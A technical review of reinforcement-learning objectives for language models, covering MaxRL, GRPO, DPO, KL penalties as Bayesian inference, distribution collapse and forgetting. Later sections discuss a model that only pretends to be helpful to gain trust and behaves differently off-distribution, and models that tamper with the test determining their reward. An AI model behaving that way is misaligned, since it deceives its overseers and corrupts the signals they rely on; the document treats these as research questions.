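One can estimate this by sampling $N$ answers to a prompt and averaging $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over only the correct ones, skipping the prompt if there are none. Given at least one correct answer, the expected value of that average is $\nabla p / p$. The probability of at least one correct answer is $1 - (1-p)^N$, and multiplying the two gives the formula above with $T = N$. The ordinary policy gradient differs only in dividing by the number of attempts instead of the number of successes. Increasing $N$ makes the policy gradient estimate less noisy without changing its objective, but when the average is over successes, it brings the objective closer to $\log p$.

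Davis and Recht had derived the same objective for rejection sampling, the practice of sampling answers and training on the correct ones. They also showed that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers appears gives the logarithm exactly.

Their analysis also covers GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. With many attempts, the gradient is therefore $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Dividing by the variance instead would give the gradient of the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Each of these rules changes what the training maximises, although such rules are usually justified as ways to reduce noise.

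The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ for prompts of different difficulty.

| Objective | Pass rate 0.01 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, many attempts | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Average over successes, 16 attempts | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over successes, 128 attempts | 72.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |

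A prompt with a success probability of 0.01 gets 50 times as much weight as one at 0.5 under log-likelihood, and five times as much under the idealised formula for GRPO. With only 16 attempts per prompt, Davis and Recht's formula gives GRPO weights of about 3.7 at 0.01 and 1.9 at 0.5, so in practice GRPO favours hard prompts much less than it would under the idealised formula. Unlike the other two objectives, GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves.

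### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first tested their method, MaxRL, on image classification, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. The model received a reward of 1 for naming the right class. An ordinary policy gradient made little progress from its low initial accuracy, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary supervised training.

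In an experiment that trained small transformers to find paths through a million different mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed an ordinary policy gradient with 128. With 16 attempts, it outperformed GRPO with 128. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model trained for 50 passes over one set of school mathematics problems. The other methods improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes, but MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and continued to improve. Models trained with the other methods also lost much of the original model's ability to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

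The largest experiment used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 attempts per prompt. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. When the models could make many attempts, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

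With 16 attempts, MaxRL is still far from maximum likelihood on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.01 its weight is 14.9, while the maximum-likelihood weight is 100. MaxRL also differs from GRPO in two ways, giving more weight to hard prompts and less to very easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's emphasis on easy prompts contributes to its loss of variety. The results support MaxRL's weights over GRPO's, but they don't show which of the two differences matters more.

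### Whether the logarithm is the principled choice

Tajwar and colleagues make the stronger claim that maximum likelihood is the principled objective for tasks with right and wrong answers. They think people use expected reward only because sampling an answer isn't differentiable. A classifier learns by maximising the log-probability of the correct label, and they see no reason to treat a model differently because it reasons before it answers.

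Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer $\log p$, or any other increasing function of the pass rate $p$, to $p$ itself. They point out that $\log p$ is the likelihood of the data only if each prompt has a single correct answer. If a prompt has many correct proofs, the objective does not depend on which of them the model produces, while maximum likelihood on a dataset of proofs would train the model to reproduce their frequencies. One can still call $\log p$ a likelihood by treating "the answer was correct" as the observation, as control-as-inference does with optimality, but the designer stipulates that event instead of observing it, and could equally have stipulated another.

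Choosing between the pass rate and its logarithm as the objective does not affect the best policy for a single prompt, or for many prompts that the model can solve with certainty, although training may approach that policy at very different speeds. In the two-action example, with fresh samples, both objectives lead to $q = 1$. Davis and Recht compare this to choosing between two standard classification losses, which give the same boundary when the classes are separable.

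The choice changes the optimum when a model must trade one prompt against another. Suppose limited capacity allows only the following two models.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on prompt 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate on prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Average pass rate | 0.505 | 0.450 |
| Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| Average of $\log p$ | −2.30 | −0.80 |
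| Average pass@10 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

Expected reward and GRPO rank the first model higher, while log-likelihood ranks the second higher. The first model is better for a user who gets one answer per prompt, but the second is much better for a user who can make ten attempts and check them. This fits the log-likelihood ranking, since the logarithm is a weighted sum of pass@k over all $k$. The right objective therefore depends on how people will use the model. The logarithm also gives the most weight to prompts the model never seems to solve, including any whose answer key is wrong.

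A model that solved every maze would be optimal under all the objectives, so the maze results for MaxRL are evidence that the logarithm helps training make progress. That is a good practical reason to use it, but most of the experiments with MaxRL don't directly test whether it is the right definition of success.

### Preference training and maximum likelihood

For many tasks nobody can write a checker, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer. One approach fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model on that reward. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues (2026) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches give the same result under idealised conditions.

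Both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose one fits $r$ by maximum likelihood and then maximises expected reward plus entropy at a temperature of 1. The best policy gives each response a probability of $e^{r(y)}/Z$, where $Z$ depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

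$$\log \pi(y_1) - \log \pi(y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2).$$

The policy predicts the same preferences as the reward model it came from. If people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 80% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the policy makes $y_1$ four times as likely as $y_2$. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons would give the same ratio.

The proof assumes exact optimisation and matching sets of reward functions and policies. Every available reward function must equal the log-probability that some available policy gives to a response, and vice versa. If training penalises departures from a starting model, the proof also assumes that the available policies include the best unrestricted ones. The comparisons need not cover all possible responses.

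Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on summarising online posts. They used the same preference data, starting model and DPO loss, and varied only the source of the training pairs. The offline version used the original pairs, while the online version sampled 25 summaries per post from the current model, ranked them with a learned reward model, and trained on the best and worst. An AI judge compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of these comparisons after offline training and 52.2% after a second pass over the data. Online training starting from the offline model raised the win rate to 59.3%, without any new human judgements.

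This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the language model adds none. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A large network can learn a simple function from less data, so the reward model becomes accurate sooner than a policy fitted directly. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward. The two-stage method therefore searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct fitting searches all policies. They also prove that direct fitting would give the same result if it could be restricted to this smaller set.

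A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Online training was then tested on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, it raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the score measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online training did not help (0.352 against 0.354).

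These tests could have counted against the explanation, but their results agreed with it. Swamy and colleagues also ran experiments to challenge five rival explanations, such as better regularisation and easier optimisation, though they do not claim to have ruled them out completely. The evidence comes mainly from one summarisation task, and a two-word summary leaves less room for improvement of any kind. Still, the result shows how a conversion can preserve the best policy in theory but change how much data a learner needs to find it.

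### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied it to language models as an alternative to token-by-token maximum likelihood. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Beyond Imitation* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is already inverse reinforcement learning. They show that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, a 2021 method.

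That method looks for action values $Q$ that explain the expert's choices. Let $V$ be the soft maximum of $Q$ at a temperature of 1, so that the corresponding policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. For an expert's text of $H$ tokens, the method maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0).$$

If the value after the last token is zero, the terms can be regrouped so that each $V(s_t)$ is paired with the $Q$ of the same step:

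$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises. The derivation requires no discounting, exactly one possible next state after each token, and no extra penalty on the inferred reward. The first two conditions hold for text generation.

The inferred reward for a token is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, which differs from $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ only by potential shaping. A fine-tuned model therefore defines a reward for every token, but this reward contains no information beyond what is already in the model. Maximising the expected value of $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ plus entropy is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$, and the solution is the fine-tuned model. Likewise, any policy maximises this objective when the reward is its own log-probabilities.

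Li and colleagues did improve their models with a different reward,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. They trained four models on this reward with REINFORCE, using the same prompts as before. On three sets of instructions, an AI judge preferred the new responses to those of the fine-tuned models between 55% and 67% of the time. Without the halfway copy, the gains disappeared, and most win rates fell below 50%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a reward made from them alone favours short responses.

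Subtracting the halfway copy does not follow from the equivalence, and much earlier or later copies worked less well. The reward is positive for tokens that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, so training on it moves the model further in the same direction. Success conditioning can similarly take larger steps by raising the ratio of two fitted policies to a power.

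## Reward with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, and what the trained model pursues

Developers who train a language model on a reward usually also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. In the standard recipe, which dates from 2019, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, and developers train the language model to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

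Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a temperature that sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from $\pi_0$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this training is a Bayesian update of the original model. The mathematics is sound, but it describes the objective's optimum, and people disagree about what it implies for a trained network.

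### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$:

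$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big] + \beta \log Z = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Relative entropy policy search uses the same exponential weights, with the behaviour policy in place of the original model.

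Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, with the rewards in the table.

| Response | Reward | Original model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.503 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.596 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the model still gives A, the worst response, half the time. At 0.1 it almost never does, but it still gives B often, because the original model was five times as likely to give B as C. Always giving C would earn a reward of 1 minus a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 20 = 0.30$, for a total of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the optimum.

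In the two-action example, suppose the original model is the behaviour policy, which chooses both actions equally often. The KL penalty then acts as an entropy bonus, so the optimum is the same as for control as inference with the dynamics held fixed. At a temperature of 0.2, the optimal policy plays safe 82% of the time. If the original model played safe only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at the same temperature would play safe 33% of the time and earn 0.50.

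### Reading the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence. The formula for $\pi^*$ updates the odds of two responses in the same way. The original model gives B five times the probability of C. At a temperature of 0.1, the reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of C by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so C becomes about 1.5 times as likely as B. Korbak and colleagues call the original model the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ the evidence, and $\pi^*$ the posterior.

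The comparison is exact if the reward is the logarithm of a probability, as with the optimality variable in control as inference. Suppose the reward of a response $y$ is $\log P(\text{pass} \mid y)$, where $P(\text{pass} \mid y)$ is its probability of passing some test. At a temperature of 1, the optimum is the original model's distribution given that the response passed. One could sample from it without any training by generating responses from the original model and discarding those that fail the test. At a temperature of 1/50, the formula raises the pass probability to the 50th power, as if the response had passed 50 independent runs of the test. On this reading, a developer who lowers the temperature to get more reward is claiming to have much stronger evidence.

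Many rewards have no obvious interpretation as evidence. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) contrast two rewards for a model that produces simulated camera images. A reward of 1 if there is a cat in the frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. A rating of how beautiful people find the image might correspond to a more beautiful world, to one rater's tastes, or to a simulated person trying to please the rater. They suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

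For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman gives a simple formula. If the original model's pass rate is $A$, the optimum's pass rate is

$$\frac{A\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Reaching a pass rate of 90% requires a temperature of 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it passes half the time. The same temperature can therefore produce a strong update for one model and a weak one for another. As the temperature approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers has the same target.

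The Bayesian reading also assumes that the policy controls every event whose probability the update changes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the equivalence for whole trajectories. In a random environment, however, exact conditioning also raises the probability of lucky events, which is why it could favour the gamble in the two-action example. This problem arises when the model uses a search engine or talks to a person, but not when it only writes text.

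### Distribution collapse

Without the penalty, the best policy in the three-response example always gives C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a flaw in the objective. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would prevent it. They cite reports of repetitive or less fluent text from reward training in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A model that always gives one response also can't express uncertainty through its probabilities, and there is no point in asking it several times and comparing the answers.

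They go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a KL divergence without maximising reward work well. But whether collapse is a flaw depends on the task. Someone who wants the best available answer to a question does not want a model that gives a worse one 40% of the time. Where variety matters, a designer could reward it directly, and the original model's distribution may not have the right kind of variety.

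Maximizing expected reward also does not always require collapse. If B and C both earned 1, every mixture of them would be optimal. Right-or-wrong rewards normally produce many such ties, and a tiny KL penalty then selects the filtered model from among the optimal policies.

A KL penalty does not guarantee much variety, though. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty rules out collapse, because the optimum gives positive probability to every response the original model could produce. But that probability may be negligible. In the example, at a temperature of 0.01, B has a probability of about one in 100 million. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with weak penalties and equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. With the usual penalty, two correct answers with equal rewards keep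 the ratio they had in the original model, so if that model used one method a hundred times as often as the other, the optimum does too.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse. If the learner treats the divided reward as a constant in each update, its average update is $\sum_o R(o)\, \nabla \log p(o)$. This is the gradient of a weighted log-likelihood, and following it without a penalty makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the two-action example, $q$ would stop at 0.636, which is also the result of one round of reward-weighted regression.

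### When training misses the optimum

The identity for $J$ shows that reward training with the usual penalty minimises reverse KL to the posterior. If the network can't represent the posterior, it may cover only a small part of it. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The original model is correct 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it chooses the last.

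At a temperature of 0.2, the trained model gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. At a temperature of 0.1, the trained model gave 97% to 000 alone. Fitting the same limited model to the filtered model by forward KL kept more variety, but the fitted model's pass rate was only 39%.

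Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the model's limitations, but these do not explain the last stage of the collapse. A model that copies the previous token can start with any of the three tokens and still always be correct. Spreading its probability over 000, 111 and 222 would therefore earn as much reward as always producing 000, with a smaller KL penalty. Gradient ascent evidently did not reach this better solution. Dymetman also found collapse at low temperatures when the trained model could represent the filtered model exactly.

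The direction of the penalty is a separate choice. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for a penalty of $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the original model's responses. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_0(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number above the largest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.07, 0.12 and 0.81. This penalty preserves much more of A than the usual one, but it also gives C a larger share. The weights are no longer exponential in the reward, so the Bayesian formula does not apply.

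The usual penalty, reverse KL, increases only slightly when a model drops an uncommon behaviour. *ARMOR* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, where strengthening this penalty sharply reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ but reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ much more slowly.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more serious failure, in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose for a while and then fell abruptly. They trained models from two families with several common methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies, where a strategy is a group of solutions that training tends to reinforce together. They also prove that a fixed penalty can't stop probability from concentrating on one strategy when its reward advantage is large enough. For two strategies that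 start out equally likely, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the better one 99% of the probability once its advantage reaches 4.6 times the temperature.

The formula explains the concentration but not the loss of accuracy. On the training prompts, the optimum's expected reward is never below the original model's, and lowering the temperature never reduces it. Huang and colleagues therefore also argue that solving a varied set of problems requires a minimum number of strategies. As a remedy, they prompt the model with different solution methods during training and stop any one of them from growing much faster than the others. Training with this remedy remained stable and improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points.

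### The same formula in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Instead of computing a policy from a reward, it computes the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on differences in reward, so $Z$ cancels again. The loss for a comparison in which the person chose $y_1$ is

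$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right).$$

This is an ordinary supervised loss on a fixed dataset.

Suppose the original model's odds of giving C rather than B are 1 to 5, and people prefer C to B 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, this preference multiplies the odds by 4, so the trained model still gives B slightly more often than C. At a temperature of 0.5, it multiplies them by 16, so C becomes about three times as likely as B.

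The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared responses change relative to each other. A network can therefore fit a comparison while lowering both probabilities and raising that of a third response that nobody has judged. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective determines the probability of every response, but a limited set of comparisons does not.

### A conditional predictor or an agent

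A pretrained language model predicts text. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training it with rewards leaves it a predictor, now of text that meets some condition, or turns it into an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The question matters to them because they hope to get useful work from predictors without building agents whose goals might conflict with people's.

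The Bayesian result supports the hypothesis to some extent. If training reached the optimum, the model's outputs would have exactly the same distribution as those of a predictor that had learned the evidence in the reward. But the result concerns only the outputs. A network that predicts what a helpful assistant would write could give the same responses to every training prompt as one that writes helpfully in order to gain people's trust. The two networks would receive the same reward and the same KL penalty, since both depend only on the responses and their probabilities. They could still behave differently on a prompt unlike any in training.

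Even if the network remains a predictor, the reward may not determine which condition it has learned. For example, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for helpfulness might predict the output of a very helpful AI, the output of an AI pretending to be helpful, or helpful text from any source.

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss signs that real training departs from the Bayesian optimum. Models trained on rewards often get stuck on one successful kind of response, whereas the optimum would also produce other kinds that were equally good and equally likely before training. In earlier experiments on reward models, an explicit KL penalty led to a higher reward-model score than early stopping at the same distance from the original model, but it did not improve the true reward. They take this as weak evidence that any method of limiting the distance may be enough, though they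 note that a higher score at the same distance means the model learned a different policy.

Using a supervised loss does not remove the uncertainty about what the trained model pursues. Fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring outputs seems to them essentially equivalent to a reward update, because the reward determines which outputs it trains on. They see one advantage in the Decision Transformer, since a user can request a moderate reward instead of the highest one. But they think it could be more dangerous than ordinary reward training if used carelessly, because a user could request a reward far higher than any in the data.

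### Reward as a weight on updates

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, training a model on reward does not by itself make it pursue reward. In Williams's policy gradient, the reward is a number that multiplies the update, so it determines how much training strengthens the computations that produced an action. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would take the reward and skip the pizza. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO that do not learn a model of the environment.

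Experiments with CoinRun, a simple platform game, show that a trained policy can pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so going right earned just as much reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right. Supervised learning has the same problem when two rules fit every labelled example. The failure shows that the training data did not determine which goal the network would learn, not that reward has no influence on goals.

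Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute. Many methods train a value function to predict future reward, and some search through possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward. Such a system contains a component that selects actions for their expected reward. A Decision Transformer takes a desired return as an input. Turner concedes much of this by restricting his claim to policy gradients, but language-model training mostly uses policy gradients, so the disagreement about those models remains.

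Another reply is that training might favour a model that deliberately pursued reward, because such a model would score well. But gradient descent changes a network in small steps and does not compare all possible networks, so it may not find such a model, even though the objective would rank it highly.

Training on a model's own samples also creates a feedback loop that training on fixed data lacks. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probability 0.5 each, and both earn a reward of 1. In each round, it samples ten answers and is refit to them by maximum likelihood. Chance makes one answer more common in some batch, and the refit model then samples the next batch with that imbalance. On average, the probability that two new samples differ falls by a tenth per round, from 0.5 to 0.06 after 20 rounds. Eventually the model always gives the same answer. A model refit 20 times to the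 same ten recorded answers would keep their original proportions.

Because of the loop, a model's early behaviour affects what it learns later. Training never reinforces tampering in a model that never tries to tamper with the test that determines its reward, but a single success makes another attempt more likely, and tampering can become more common in the data. A policy can also have an incentive to influence its future data, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Treating reward as a weight explains each update but leaves out this dependence between updates.

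Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a faulty test, does not show what the model pursues, because training may have reinforced that particular trick. Applying Turner's definition requires a different experiment, in which the model understands that a new action would bring reward without completing the task, and has never been reinforced for anything similar.

### Drift under supervised and reinforcement training

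In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning disturb a model's existing abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared them at equal performance on the new task. GRPO left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

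To find out why, they used a small network that classified pictures of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many policies were perfect. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, outputs "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit the rest of the time. The closest policy that is always correct outputs "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.69. Labeling the picture "8" every time is equally correct, but a network that imitates those labels has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the original.

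The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment, under both kinds of training, and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the supervised learner labels from the closest perfect policy, it forgot less than the reward-trained network. Supervised training on the outputs of a reward-trained network matched that network's results. The supervised loss therefore did not cause the forgetting.

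They then separated two features of reward training on the science task, sampling from the current model and learning from incorrect answers. A method that sampled from the current model but trained only on the correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the important difference is the source of the data.

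Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the perfect policy closest to the original, even without a penalty. One condition is that the set of available policies is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks. The theorem also measures closeness by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ best predicted forgetting, though both predicted it well in the digit experiment. Dymetman's collapsing sequence model shows that gradient training can end far from the closest solution.

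Chen, Razin and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter model as supervised data. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's gains on the new task and average losses on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
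|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These runs are not matched for gain, but on two of the three tasks GRPO gained more while forgetting almost nothing. In one extreme case, an automatic judge preferred the model's conversational replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO.

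Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. So the penalty that makes the Bayesian formula exact is not the main reason that reward-trained models stay close to the original. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little, although they learned less than those trained with GRPO.

The most informative comparison uses the original model's own correct answers as supervised data. With unlimited data and an exact fit, this training would produce the filtered model, which is the closest policy to the original that is always correct. But with up to five answers per prompt and two passes over the data, the networks lost much of their performance on other tasks. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on general knowledge this way, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points and its measured divergence from the original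 was 39.3. With GRPO, the figures were 0.3 and 4.1. The optimum of the supervised loss was therefore a poor predictor of how far the network moved.

Divergence on the new task doesn't fully explain forgetting either. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a practical way to estimate forgetting, but its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 across the models and tasks that Chen and colleagues checked. In the general-knowledge case, supervised training on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence (48.4) than training on the network's own answers, but a smaller loss on other tasks (28.9 points).

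Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of reward training with the two directions of KL, and their simulations show that the usual labels for these directions can be misleading. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks. When the model had one peak, training with forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL, as expected from its label, "mass-covering". When the model had two peaks, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the old one almost intact, while forward KL took some probability from the old peak. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

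Reward training may restore abilities that supervised training has damaged. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards. Face cards were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. An 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% early in supervised training and fell to 9.0% by the end, and reward training then raised it to 15.4%. After too much supervised training, the recovery was only partial. Reward training always followed supervised training, so the experiment does not compare the two from the same starting point.

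The supervised loss can work well if the training data come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues had a model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Its accuracy was about the same as, or higher than, that from training on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass also takes less compute than sampling at every step, as GRPO does.
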